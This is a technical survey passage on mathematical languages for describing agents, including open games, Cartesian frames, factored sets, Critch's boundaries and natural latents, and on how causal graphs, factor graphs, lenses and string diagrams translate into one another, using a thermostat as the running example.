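This process evaluates a rule but doesn't improve it. To improve a rule, the thermostat must compare the values that different settings would lead to. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show that no optic can represent that step in the same way. This makes sense because a lens evaluates the future only at the result of its own move. Choosing is therefore not part of the wiring, much as the selection function is not part of the arena.

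Most learning programs aren't given the probabilities in advance and have to learn from single experiences. Suppose the thermostat heats a cold room, gets a reward of 0.7 when the room becomes warm, and then tries "on" again as an experiment. Its current estimates for a warm room are 0.65 for "on" and 0.8 for "off". A method called SARSA moves its estimate for heating a cold room towards 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.65, or about 1.03, because it uses the setting the thermostat actually chose. Q-learning uses the setting with the highest estimate instead, which gives 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 1.1. In the diagrams, SARSA has one policy, while Q-learning has a second, internal one that never acts on the world.

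Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto add a set of states, an initial state and a rule for getting from each round to the next, so that the program can run repeatedly. They see the range of algorithms that fit their approach as strong evidence that it is natural. That range is evidence that the language is flexible, but they do not derive a new algorithm or a new guarantee about an old one. They also keep the set of available actions fixed for simplicity, although in practice it often depends on the state, a dependence that polynomial functors handle well.

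### What an open game takes for granted

Ghani and colleagues acknowledge that Nash equilibrium is part of the definition of an open game. A modeller can replace maximising with another selection function, or allow approximate equilibria, but must still specify which choices are acceptable. An open game can't be used to discover that a system has no goal, because every decision box comes with one. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues accept this, and remark that agency belongs to the model of a system and not to the system itself. Their view is close to that of the researchers who use coalgebras to study as-if agency.

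We can draw a boundary around any part of a diagram and treat the rest as its context. Hedges borrows the image of three people talking in a room, each of whom is the system from his own point of view while the other two are the environment. But the modeller has to draw the diagram first and fix the observations, moves and payoffs at every join.

Other researchers start from different basic objects. In *A categorical representation of games*, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2023) represent a whole game as a network of outcomes. For each player, one kind of link shows which outcomes the player can switch between alone, and another shows which outcomes the player prefers. Their arrows go from one complete game to another and preserve both kinds of link. This makes games easier to compare, while open games are more convenient for assembling them. *Game Petri Nets* (2026) studies how the outcome of one game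 can make another possible. It treats open games as complementary because they describe the flow of information inside a single game.

The strongest assumption is that a history and a payoff function contain everything about the environment that matters to a choice. Two rooms with the same history and payoffs are therefore the same context, even if one is real and the other simulated. This is convenient for modelling a thermostat, but it causes problems when the environment can examine the agent. Suppose an electricity company inspects thermostats and charges extra for any rule that would heat a warm room. In a cold room, "always on" and the usual rule make the same move, so any payoff function gives them the same payoff and cannot apply the charge to only one of them. A modeller can fix this by treating the whole rule as the move, but only after realising that the rule will be inspected.

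## Cartesian frames and factored sets: attempts to stop assuming the variables and the boundary

Writing down an open game requires first fixing its observations, moves and payoffs. Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Abram Demski, thought the usual languages for agents all assumed too much of this kind. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) objected that they start from an agent and an environment that exchange inputs and outputs in a simple, stable way, and that they assume one particular way of dividing the world into variables.

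The sixth case is a pair of alternatives, Cartesian frames and finite factored sets. Garrabrant developed both within agent foundations, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Researchers in the field took the other five languages from statistics, computer science, economics and pure mathematics.

### A table of options, environments and worlds

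A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a function that gives a world for each pair. We can draw it as a table with the elements of A as rows, the elements of E as columns, and worlds as entries. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes it as a generalised decision matrix. A frame contains no probabilities and does not require utilities.

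The thermostat's four rules and the heater's two possible wirings make a small frame. The worlds here are the possible patterns of heating:

| Rule | Wires straight | Wires crossed |
|---|---|---|
| always on | always heated | never heated |
| always off | never heated | always heated |
| on if cold, off if warm | heated only when cold | heated only when warm |
| off if cold, on if warm | heated only when warm | heated only when cold |

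A frame has no built-in inputs and outputs. In place of outputs, Garrabrant considers which facts the agent can make true or false. The agent can ensure a fact that holds in every world of some row, and can prevent a fact that fails in every world of some row. It controls a fact if it can do both. In this table, the thermostat can't ensure that a cold room gets heat, because crossing the wires reverses every rule. But it can ensure that the heating depends on the temperature by choosing either of the last two rows, and prevent this by choosing either of the first two. So the thermostat controls whether the heating depends on the temperature, but not in which direction.

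Garrabrant replaces the notion of an input with that of a fact the agent can condition its choices on. An agent observes a fact if, for any two rows, there is a row that matches the first in worlds where the fact is true and the second in worlds where it is false. Suppose the worlds also recorded how the wires run. An agent that could test the wires first would choose one of the four rules for each of the two wirings, so it would have 4 × 4 = 16 rows. One of these rows uses the ordinary rule if the wires are straight and the reversed rule if they are crossed, so the room gets heat only when it is cold. Levine argued that a device would need a model of its surroundings to keep succeeding across such rewirings. A frame records that the device has the extra rows, but not how the device works.

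Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both observe and control the same fact, provided there is at least one possible environment. If it could, one of its options would make the fact true exactly when it was false, which is impossible. Garrabrant takes this as a hint of time's direction, since what an agent can observe has to come before what it can still affect.

Under this definition, an agent with a single row counts as observing everything, because it has no choices to adjust. The installed thermostat, which has only one rule, therefore "observes" its own wiring. Garrabrant accepts odd results like this and explains that, in a theory of choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever a choice can depend on.

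### Moving the boundary

Two frames are equivalent if they match after we delete duplicate rows and columns. Duplicates often appear when we describe the worlds in less detail. If we record only whether the heating depends on the temperature, "always on" and "always off" become the same row, as do the other two rules, and the two wirings become the same column. The frame shrinks to two rows and one column, so the electrician's work makes no difference at this level of description.

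Frames are the same as Chu spaces, which mathematicians had already studied in connection with linear logic. An arrow from one frame to another is a pair of functions, one carrying the first agent's options forward to the second agent's, and the other carrying the second environment's options back to the first's. Any option for the first agent and any option for the second environment must produce the same world whichever frame we combine them in. This resembles a lens, except that the backward function can't depend on the agent's choice.

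Garrabrant and colleagues use these arrows to define subagents, which come in two basic kinds. An additive subagent has fewer rows and the same columns, like a thermostat whose maker has ruled out "always on". A multiplicative subagent is like a member of a team. A thermostat rule has one setting for cold rooms and one for warm rooms, so two people could choose one each. The person choosing for cold rooms has two rows, "on" and "off", and four columns, one for each combination of the other person's choice and the wiring. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can get every subagent by removing rows and then moving part of what remains into the environment.

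With Cartesian frames, redrawing an agent's boundary is an operation with its own theorems, and the same agent can belong to several larger ones. This is an advance on the other languages, in which redrawing the boundary usually means starting a new model. But the theory doesn't determine which boundary to draw. It applies equally well if we swap rows and columns, which makes the wiring the agent and the thermostat its environment.

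### The assumption of free choice

Garrabrant says that the theory's most fundamental building block is an agent that can freely choose from a set of options. The theory describes what the agent could do, and leaves what it does or should do for later. So we can't use a frame to determine whether a thermostat has four options or one. If we give the thermostat four rows, we are describing someone who has not yet chosen its rule, as with the decision in an open game.

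A frame also assumes that every row can occur with every column. Suppose the electrician inspects the thermostat and crosses the wires only if it has the ordinary rule. Neither column of the table describes this electrician, so the modeller has to replace the two wirings with the electrician's possible plans. A plan assigns one of two wirings to each of the four rules, so there are 2⁴ = 16 columns. Because each row is a whole rule, the frame can also represent the electricity company that charges for rules it dislikes, a case that caused trouble for open games. The modeller still has to know about the inspection to choose the right columns.

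Garrabrant later became dissatisfied with frames for a different reason. In Filan's podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant explained that frames still relied on an assumed split into an agent's part and an environment's part, each of which can vary while the other stays fixed. Finite factored sets are an attempt to say what such a split consists of and how one might discover it.

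### Factored sets: every question is a variable

Judea Pearl's approach to causal inference starts with a collection of variables and a probability distribution over them. In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant argues that the phrase "given a collection of variables" leaves out much of the work, which is choosing the variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may then reason correctly about the wrong variables.

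*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts instead with a finite set of possibilities and treats every partition of it, meaning every way of dividing it into groups, as a variable. Each partition corresponds to a question, and its groups are the possible answers. A factorisation is a set of these questions, called factors. No factor has only one possible answer, and every combination of answers, one for each factor, fits exactly one possibility.

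The set {00, 01, 10, 11} has four factorisations. One consists of the single question "which member is it?". Each of the other three uses two of these questions: what is the first bit, what is the second bit, and do the bits match? The number of factorisations grows quickly but unevenly with the size of the set. A set of eight has 1,681, while a set of seven has only the trivial one, because seven is prime. Garrabrant therefore lets the factored set be larger than the set of observable worlds, with a function from the factored set to the observable worlds.

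Three definitions follow:

1. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it.
2. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
3. One question is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before it if the other's history also contains something more.

The thermostat's frame gives a factored set of eight rule-and-wiring pairs, with the rule and the wiring as factors. The question of whether the heating depends on the temperature has the history {rule}, and the question of whether a cold room gets heat has the history {rule, wiring}. The first question is therefore strictly before the second and orthogonal to the wiring. Garrabrant remarks that any factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that no longer specifies which factor is the agent.

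But this order depends on the choice of factors. We can split the rule into the setting for cold rooms and the setting for warm ones, which gives three factors for the same eight possibilities. The first question's history is now {cold setting, warm setting}, and the second's is {cold setting, wiring}. Neither history contains the other, so neither question comes before the other. The thermostat hasn't changed, so we need a reason to prefer one factorisation before we can say what came first.

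### What two bits can reveal about time

Garrabrant's main result is that two questions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. The result also holds for conditional independence, with a more complicated definition of history. If we observe that two variables are independent, we can therefore guess that they are orthogonal and work out what that implies about time.

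Suppose a thermostat sends a signal to a heater over an unreliable link. When the link fails, the heater does the opposite of what it should. Let the first bit, X, be 1 if the signal is "on", and the second, Y, be 1 if the heater is off. Then X xor Y, which is 1 when the bits differ, is 1 exactly when the link works.

| Bits | Signal | Heater | Link | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | off | on | fails | 0.01 |
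| 01 | off | off | works | 0.09 |
| 10 | on | on | works | 0.81 |
| 11 | on | off | fails | 0.09 |

A causal modeller given only X and Y would find them dependent, because 00 has probability 0.01, not the 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082 it would have if they were independent. This dependence fits an arrow from X to Y, an arrow from Y to X, or a hidden common cause, so the modeller couldn't tell from it which variable came first.

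X is independent of X xor Y. The signal is "on" with probability 0.9, the link works with probability 0.9, and both happen with probability 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9. The other three rows also multiply correctly. Y is not independent of X xor Y, so X and Y are not interchangeable.

We write V for X xor Y. If we treat this independence as orthogonality, the histories of X and V have no factors in common. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history belongs to the history of Y or V. It can't belong to V's, so it belongs to Y's. By the same argument, Y's history also contains V's. V's history isn't empty, because V varies, so Y's history contains all of X's and at least one factor that X's lacks. X is therefore strictly before Y in every factored set that fits the data.

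A causal modeller who thought of adding the link as a third node would also find that the signal and the link both point to the heater. The advantage of factored sets is that the modeller doesn't have to think of adding the link, because all 15 partitions of the four worlds are variables from the start. A causal graph with all 15 as nodes would not work, since many of them are functions of one another.

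The same method can test whether a concept is natural. In the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle, we can describe things as green or blue, or as "grue" or "bleen", which mix colour with some other property. Garrabrant considers a symbol that is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. If "grue" means a green 0 or a blue 1, the method classifies number and colour as primitive and grue as computed from them. In the heater example, the signal and the link are primitive, and the heater's state is derived.

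### What the inference has to assume

The most important assumption is that the independence comes from how the system works and isn't a coincidence. In a different system, the heater could come on first, with probability 0.82, and a sensor could then report "on" with probability 0.988 if the heater is on and 0.5 if it is off. This produces the same four probabilities, but Y comes first. Garrabrant's method excludes this system because X is independent of X xor Y only if the numbers are finely tuned. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* notes that Pearl's method relies on a similar assumption, called faithfulness.

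Such coincidences are sometimes hard to avoid. If X and Y are independent fair coin flips, then X, Y and X xor Y are pairwise independent. Treating every independence as orthogonality would then put X strictly before Y and Y strictly before X. Garrabrant acknowledged to Filan that simple fractions such as a half cause trouble, although a reasoner with no grounds for preferring one outcome would use exactly those fractions. Adding symmetries to the factored set might fix this, but the idea has not yet been developed.

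Data also rarely establish exact independence. If the link failed 11 per cent of the time after "off" and 10 per cent after "on", the argument would no longer apply, but it would take tens of thousands of trials to notice. The trials must be an unfiltered sample, and the set must be finite, or at least have finitely many factors. For an infinite string of bits, there is no smallest set of factors that determines whether the string has finitely many ones, because any tail of the string is enough and we can always drop another bit.

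Even when all this holds, "before" means only that one variable depends on fewer of the sources of randomness than another. That usually matches the order of events, but the definition doesn't involve clock time.

### Forecasts, loops and interventions

Garrabrant wanted this theory of time to solve a problem about agents. Someone choosing a move in a game forecasts the outcome. The forecast influences the move, and the move influences the outcome. If we treat the forecast and the outcome as one variable, we get a causal loop. Garrabrant suggests treating the forecast as a less detailed version of the outcome. Anything that settles the outcome also settles a less detailed version of it, so the forecast can't come later than the outcome. The order can then be forecast, move, outcome, with no loop.

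This works neatly only if the forecast is a function of the outcome, and Filan objected that forecasts can be wrong. Garrabrant agreed, but said exact functions are still useful in simplified models. Garrabrant also admitted being more confused about how to define an agent than before developing factored sets. An earlier idea was that agency lets the future affect the past through the agent's model of the future. That definition fits less well with a theory that orders time so that such influence no longer runs backward.

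Interventions also become less straightforward. In a causal graph with an arrow from the signal to the heater, do(heater = on) has one meaning. In the factored set, we can turn the heater on by changing the signal or by changing the link, and nothing in the set determines which to use. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if its value fixes every factor in its history, which makes it detailed enough to avoid this ambiguity. The signal meets this condition, but the heater doesn't. This seems a fair warning about ordinary counterfactuals, which are often vague in the same way, but it makes the theory less convenient for planning experiments.

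### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in the more familiar language of random variables and explains more clearly why causal graphs struggle with levels of description. Suppose a sensor turns the exact temperature T into a reading R, "cold" or "warm", and an unreliable heater H responds to the reading. Once we know R, learning T doesn't help us predict H, and once we know T, learning R doesn't help either, because T determines R. But H does depend on T and R together. No causal graph can show exactly this pattern, because by the rule for reading independence off a graph, the first two facts would imply that H is independent of T and R together.

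In a factored space model, H's history contains R's sources of randomness and some of H's own, which gives the correct pattern. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues now call orthogonality "structural independence". They prove its link to statistical independence for any discrete variables on the space, including functions of other variables. They also show that an independence is structural if it holds under all sufficiently small changes to the probabilities of the factors, so we don't have to check every distribution.

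Any causal graph can be translated into such a model, which has one factor per variable for each combination of that variable's parents' values. The thermostat's graph gives one factor for R1, two for H and four for R2, seven in all. Each of R2's factors gives the room's response to one combination of present temperature and setting. A variable's ancestors in the graph come before it in the model.

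These factors have to be independent, which matters if we read them as answers to "what if?" questions. Suppose a cold room became warm with the heater on. Of the two earlier versions of the room's equation, one gave a probability of 1/9 that it would have warmed anyway, and the other gave 0. In the factored model, what the room would do with the heater off is independent of what it does with the heater on, so the probability is 0.1. No experiment could distinguish these three answers, and the factored model gives 0.1 only because of how the translation sets up the factors.

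Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues point out that every distribution also has a trivial model with a single factor, in which every variable that isn't constant has the same history. So we can infer a richer factorisation from data only if we also require that the independences we see have a structural explanation. They also credit earlier work by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens, which used the independence of functions of variables to infer causes in the case of two binary variables.

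### Critch's boundaries

Factored sets give a detailed account of variables but do very little to identify which of them make up an agent. Andrew Critch addressed that question in a 2022 series of posts called *«Boundaries»*. Critch's examples include cell membranes, skins, fences and national borders, which all partly separate what is inside from what is outside.

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the world into an interior V, an active boundary A through which the system acts, a passive boundary P through which the world acts on it, and an environment E. Critch then measures two leaks. Writing V′ and A′ for the values at the next step, infiltration is

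I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

which is the information that the environment gives about the system's next state beyond what the system's present state and boundary already give. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. A good boundary keeps both small.

Critch's definition is related to the Markov blanket but handles memory better. The thermostat that waits for two cold readings failed the usual blanket condition because its stored reading carries information about the walls of the house. Here, V is the stored reading, A the setting, P the sensor's current reading and E the walls. The next stored reading and the next setting depend only on the stored and current readings, so infiltration is zero. If damp walls could short the circuit and flip the setting, and the walls were damp half the time at random, infiltration would be one bit per step. The measure can therefore represent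 a boundary that is damaged but still there, which a fixed interface can't easily do.

A stone also has a surface that keeps its inside fairly separate from its outside, so low leakage isn't enough to make something an agent. Critch adds that living systems make decisions that help maintain their boundaries. That rules out the stone, but "decision" then needs a definition. To measure the leaks, the modeller also has to first propose a division of the world into four parts and know how the world changes from one step to the next.

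### Where good variables might come from

Garrabrant's way of finding variables relies on exact patterns of independence. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Natural Latents* (2023), instead ask which hidden variables different observers must agree on. Suppose a room is either cold or warm and contains a hundred sensors, each right three times in four, with independent errors. The room's temperature has two properties. Once we know it, one sensor's reading gives us no further information about another's. And if we lose any one sensor, we can still recover the temperature almost perfectly, because the majority of the remaining 99 is wrong less than once in a million times. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent.

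The argument for agreement is short if we take two observed quantities and ignore approximation. Suppose the two quantities are independent given Alice's hidden variable, and Bob's hidden variable can be worked out from either quantity alone. If Bob's variable could still vary once we knew Alice's, the two quantities would be correlated. That would contradict their independence, so Alice's variable determines Bob's. If both variables are natural latents, the same argument works in reverse, and each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove versions that hold when the conditions are only approximately true.

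Natural latents don't always exist. For example, the temperatures of the thermostat's room at two successive moments are dependent, since the chance of warmth is 0.9 after cold and 0.8 after warm. But all four combinations can occur, so the only variable we can work out from either temperature alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't make them independent. Two observers of this room are therefore not guaranteed to agree on any hidden variable.

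Sam Eisenstat, one of Garrabrant's co-authors on factored space models, takes a broader approach in *Condensation* (2025), which looks for a whole system of hidden variables. This is like filing notes so that each question needs only a few of them. Suppose each of two rooms has a log that records the weather and that room's heater setting, with one bit for each. If we put all three bits in one file, anyone who wanted the first log would have to read three bits to learn two. It is better to keep the weather in a shared file and each setting in its own file. Eisenstat shows that if two such filing systems are both nearly as efficient as possible, their files must roughly correspond.

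This idea is more flexible than a natural latent because different groups of observations can share different things. But both require someone to specify the separate observations. If we scrambled the bits of the two logs together before filing them, we would get different files.

### Could a formalism assume nothing?

Each of these attempts gets rid of one assumption by relying on another:

| Approach | What the modeller supplies | What the theory can then work out |
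|---|---|---|
| Cartesian frames | worlds, options and environments | control, observation, subagents |
| Factored sets | worlds, with a factorisation or a probability distribution | order in time, which variables are primitive |
| Critch's boundaries | probabilities for how the world changes, and a proposed division | how much leaks through the boundary |
| Natural latents | a distribution over separate observations | a hidden variable that observers share, if there is one |
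| Condensation | a distribution over separate observations | a system of hidden variables |

A symmetry argument suggests that every theory must assume at least one of them. Suppose we have only a set of four worlds. Nothing distinguishes one world from another, so a rule for choosing variables that uses only the set must give the same result after we shuffle the worlds. Shuffling can turn any of the three two-factor factorisations into any other, so the rule must accept all three or none. Such a rule can't pick out an agent or a boundary either.

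A probability distribution helps by distinguishing some of the worlds. In the heater example, 01 and 11 both have probability 0.09, and the other two worlds each have a different probability. The only shuffle that preserves the probabilities is the one that swaps 01 and 11. That swap leaves the question "is the heater on?" unchanged, but it exchanges "is the signal on?" with "does the link work?". The four probabilities are therefore enough to identify the heater's state as the derived variable, as Garrabrant's method does. They aren't enough to determine which of the other two variables is the thermostat's signal, so even someone who accepts every assumption behind the inference needs more information to find the thermostat.

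## What carries over from one language to another, and what is lost

Every language for agents has to assume something, but some of the assumptions may belong only to the notation. One way to find out is to translate a description from one language into another and see what changes. On paper, the five main languages differ in almost every respect:

| Language | State | Interface | Composition | Source of goals | When two descriptions count as the same |
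|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | ordinary variables that link one moment to the next | labels on nodes | needs open inputs, which standard models lack | experiments on mechanisms | same results under every intervention |
| Factor graphs | ordinary edges that link one moment to the next | edges left open | sharing an edge | factors, which look just like beliefs | same distribution |
| Coalgebras | a set of states, which matter only through behaviour | fixed by the functor | no general rule | an interpreter | no observer could tell them apart |
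| Polynomial functors | a set of states | a polynomial, whose inputs depend on the output | lenses and parallel products | nothing built in | positions and directions match |
| Open games | none between plays | four sets | in sequence or side by side | a best-response relation | strategies match, with the same play, feedback and best responses |

### Coalgebras and polynomial functors describe the same machines

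The rows for coalgebras and polynomial functors describe the same machines, although they look quite different. St. Clere Smithe (2021) proves in *Some Notions of (Open) Dynamical System on Polynomial Interfaces* that discrete-time systems with a polynomial interface p are exactly the coalgebras of p.

The proof is mostly unpacking definitions. If S is the set of states, a function from S to p(S) gives each state an output and, for every input available with that output, a next state. A lens from Sy^S to p gives the same data. For a two-state thermostat with the interface 2y², there are 64 such functions, which are the machines counted earlier.

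This removes one of the contrasts in the table. Coalgebras seemed to have rigid interfaces because the functor for Moore machines, O × S^I, allows the same inputs whatever the output. Other functors let the inputs depend on the output. For example, 2S² + S has two outputs that each allow two inputs and a third that allows only one. The thermostat whose display goes blank when its battery dies is a coalgebra of this functor.

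The difference between Moore and Mealy machines also becomes a difference between interfaces. The Mealy functor (O × S)^I equals O^I × S^I, which for the thermostat is the polynomial 4y². Its four outputs are the four thermostat rules. A Mealy thermostat is therefore a Moore machine that outputs its whole rule at every step, instead of a single setting.

Users of the two languages still study different arrows. A coalgebra homomorphism relates two machines that have the same interface. For example, it can map a thermostat that counts cold readings to a simpler one by discarding the count. A lens between interfaces keeps a machine's states but changes what outsiders can see of it and send to it.

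Suppose we put the thermostat and its heater in one box, so that outsiders see "heat" or "no heat" in place of "on" or "off". No homomorphism can relate the old machine to the new one, because their outputs come from different sets. A lens can, by sending "on" to "heat" and "off" to "no heat" and passing the readings back unchanged. If the wires inside the box are crossed, the right lens sends "on" to "no heat" and "off" to "heat". Depending on the lens, the same two-state machine becomes a heater that heats after a cold reading or one that heats after a warm reading.

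Machines that behave alike on one interface still behave alike after a lens changes it, but a lens can also hide differences between machines. For example, a lens that covers the display, leaving one output instead of two, makes all 64 thermostats look the same.

The two languages match less completely once time is continuous or chance is involved. *Open Dynamical Systems as Coalgebras for Polynomial Functors* (St. Clere Smithe, 2022) extends the construction to continuous time, where running a system for an hour and then for another hour must give the same result as running it for two. In discrete time this condition holds automatically, because the rule for one step determines the result of any number of steps.

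Even for systems that involve chance, Smithe makes the output a fixed function of the state. The coin-tossing machine from the discussion of behavioural equivalence has one state and a random output, so it doesn't fit until we give it a separate state for each face of the coin. There are several kinds of stochastic coalgebra, and translating into polynomials means choosing one. That choice can determine whether the tossing machine and the repeating machine count as the same.

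### Open games are lenses with a rule of choice

Most of an open game also translates into polynomials. If X is the set of observations, Y the moves, R the payoffs and S the feedback to earlier players, then each strategy is a lens from Xy^S to Yy^R. The thermostat's decision passes nothing back, so its strategies are the four lenses from 2y to 2y^R, one for each rule. The context translates into two more lenses: a history from y to Xy^S, which specifies an observation, and a continuation from Yy^R to y, which assigns a payoff to each move. Joining the history, strategy and continuation gives a closed system.

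Translating an open game into a lens loses the best-response relation. For example, the same lens represents both a thermostat installed with the usual rule and a designer's choice of that rule. If the wires were crossed, the rule would stop being an equilibrium only in the designer's case, and the lens doesn't record this difference.

A lens also doesn't determine what its backward part means. Each of the 64 lenses from 2y² to 2y² can represent either a two-state thermostat or a strategy in a game with two observations, two moves, two payoffs and two kinds of feedback. In the thermostat, the backward part gives the next state, which affects what the machine does later. In the game, it gives the feedback to an earlier player, and then play ends. So the table correctly lists machines as having state and open games as having none, even though the same lens can represent either.

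### Two coins in a causal graph and a factor graph

Translating a causal graph into a factor graph can lose information that researchers care about. Suppose X and Y are fair coins, each showing 0 or 1, and Z = X xor Y, which is 1 when the coins differ. The causal graph X → Z ← Y shows that X and Y are independent, because under the usual rule for reading such graphs, an unobserved common effect doesn't connect its causes.

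To get a factor graph, we turn each variable's conditional probabilities into a factor. The factors for X and Y are both the constant 1/2. The factor for Z is a table of eight numbers, with a 1 wherever Z = X xor Y and a 0 elsewhere. This factor is connected to all three variables, so a path now runs from X to Y without passing through any other variable, and the graph no longer shows that X and Y are independent.

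The coins are still independent, but we have to look at the numbers to see it. For each pair of values of X and Y, the entries for the two values of Z add up to 1, so ignoring Z leaves the coins as they were. If we doubled the entries where the coins match, the factor graph would look the same, but the coins would match two times in three. No table of conditional probabilities for Z could have this effect in the causal graph, because its entries for each pair of values of X and Y must add up to 1.

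The direction of causation is harder to recover, because even the factors' values don't determine it. In the original system, X and Y are fair coins and Z = X xor Y. Suppose instead that X and Z are the fair coins and Y = X xor Z. Every factor stays the same up to a constant. But if someone sets Z to 0 from outside, X and Y remain independent in the original system, while Y becomes a copy of X in the new one. The gates that Winn added to factor graphs can represent this difference, but only if the modeller already knows which factor to switch off.

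The conversion is called moralisation when it produces an ordinary undirected graph whose nodes are the variables. It replaces the arrows with undirected edges and adds an edge between any two parents of the same variable. For the coins, this gives a triangle, which contains less information than the factor graph because it doesn't show whether the three variables share one factor or each pair has its own. Pairwise factors alone can't represent the coins' distribution. The combinations 110, 101 and 011 are all possible, so no pairwise factor can be 0 when both of its variables are 1. The product of the factors therefore can't be 0 at 111, even though that combination is impossible.

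In the causal graph for one step of the thermostat, the room's current temperature, the setting and the next temperature are all linked to each other, so there is no independence for the translation to lose. But the translation does lose the direction of the arrows, because all six ways of drawing them without a cycle, including one in which the next temperature determines the setting, become the same undirected triangle.

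*Bayesian Networks, Markov Networks, Moralisation, Triangulation* (Lorenzin and Zanasi, 2025) describes these conversions algebraically. It treats a graph as the syntax of a small language, and a functor assigns a set of values to each variable and a table of numbers to each dependence. Moralisation is then purely syntactic, because it specifies where each old table goes without using the numbers.

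Triangulation converts an undirected graph back into a directed one. Its syntactic part adds edges, and its second part computes conditional probabilities from the tables. Ordering the variables in the coin triangle as X, Y, Z gives arrows from X to Y, from X to Z and from Y to Z. The probabilities are all correct, but the arrow from X to Y is new, and the graph still doesn't show that the coins are independent. Lorenzin and Zanasi show that the two conversions don't even form an adjunction, a pair of functors that are each other's best approximate inverse. An adjunction would require one of the conversions to restore independences that are missing from the graph it starts from.

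Lorenzin and Zanasi's account also leaves out interventions. Earlier researchers had represented these with an extra box, but the two had to omit the box because the translation to undirected graphs would not have preserved it.

### Causal graphs as wiring diagrams

Causal graphs lose much less when we translate them into string diagrams, which are boxes joined by wires. Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, explain that a string diagram is both a picture and a formal expression, so we can build it from parts and assign it a meaning part by part.

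In *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability* (Fritz and Klingler, 2022), each box in a diagram represents a causal mechanism and each wire represents a variable. The diagrams belong to a Markov category, which is a category of processes, such as probabilistic ones, with operations for copying and discarding values. Its laws let us delete a box if we discard everything the box produces.

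That law preserves the independence of the coins. To compare X and Y while ignoring Z, we discard Z, so the xor box disappears and the coins are in separate pieces of the diagram. To compare them when Z is known, we cut Z's wire but keep the box. The box still correctly joins X and Y, because knowing that Z is 0 tells us that the coins match. The law fails in a factor graph because discarding one variable of an arbitrary factor can leave a weight on the others.

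Fritz and Klingler prove that checking whether the diagram separates into disconnected pieces in this way gives the same answers as the standard rule for causal graphs. They also prove that a distribution fits a diagram exactly when it has all the independences the diagram implies, as long as the category has conditional probabilities or an analogue of them. The result covers discrete and continuous variables, as well as models that record only which outcomes are possible.

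String diagrams can have open inputs and use the same box many times, so we can draw the room's response once, with inputs for the current temperature and the setting, and repeat it at every step. Causal models are therefore hard to compose mostly because of the notation.

The diagrams also show where something is copied, which ordinary formulas can leave ambiguous. Piedeleu and Zanasi point out that f(g(x), g(x)) could mean running g once and copying the result, or copying x and running g twice. They are interested in the resources used by the second run, but if g is random, the results can differ too. If a sensor is right three times in four and we copy its reading to two thermostats, they always receive the same reading. If each thermostat has its own sensor, with independent errors, the readings agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

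In an influence diagram, squares represent decisions and diamonds represent utilities. These boxes and wires have no equivalent for either, so a modeller who wants to include them has to add them separately.

### Sending a signal or sharing a variable

Methods of composing systems differ more deeply than notations for causal models do. In a polynomial wiring diagram, one system's output becomes another's input. In a factor graph, two parts share a variable, and neither sends it to the other. *An Algebra of Resource Sharing Machines* (Libkind, 2020) compares directed wiring to passing notes and sharing to talking aloud, where everyone affects and is affected by vibrations in the same air.

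Her main example uses both. In one model, a rabbit population r grows at the rate βr. In another, a fox population f grows at the rate αef, where e is the amount of prey. Foxes eat rabbits, so we send r to the second model as e. This is directed wiring. A second pair of models describes how foxes die and how rabbits get eaten. These models concern the same foxes and rabbits as the first pair, so we let them share the two populations and add up the rates:

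- rabbits: βr − γfr
- foxes: αrf − δf

The result is the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard model of predators and prey.

Sharing is also natural for a heated room. Suppose a heater warms the air at 3° an hour, and heat loss through the walls cools it at an hourly rate of half the difference between the room's temperature T and the outside temperature of 10°. Both act on the same air, so T changes at the rate 3 − 0.5(T − 10) and settles at 16°. We don't have to decide whether the heater sends something to the walls or the walls send something to the heater.

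Sharing can leave a combined machine with no next state, which can't happen with directed wiring. In one of Libkind's examples, one machine cycles through 0, 1, 2, 3, another cycles through 0, 1, 2, and their numbers must always be both odd or both even. If both are at 2, the first must go to 3 and the second to 0. One number is odd and the other even, so the combined machine has no next state, although each machine alone can run forever.

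Sharing a variable also means something different for each type of system. Factor graphs multiply their factors at a shared variable. The populations add their rates of change, and the counting machines allow only the steps on which they agree. A modeller who decides that an agent and its world share a variable therefore also has to decide how the two combine at that variable.

Libkind's main theorem gives a single framework in which each system has inputs and outputs and also exposes variables for sharing. This could help model embedded agents, which are made of the same stuff as their world. If a thermostat and the heater above it share a variable for the temperature of the thermostat's casing, the heater can melt the thermostat without sending it any input. But whoever builds the model must include that temperature among the exposed variables.

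### Theories that try to cover all of this

Libkind and Myers (2025) observe in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* that "no one can quite agree" on what a system is, and add that nobody should have to. They define a systems theory as a way to answer six questions: what a system is, what its interface is, how interfaces connect, how systems compose along those connections, what a map between two systems is, and when such maps compose along with the systems.

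A double category has two kinds of arrow. One kind describes interactions, as lenses do, and the other compares systems or interfaces, as homomorphisms do. A square made of both kinds shows when an interaction and a comparison are compatible. For example, suppose a map simplifies a thermostat by forgetting its count of cold readings. When we wire the thermostat to a room, a square turns this map into a map of the whole heated room, so we can simplify the thermostat before or after connecting it, with the same result.

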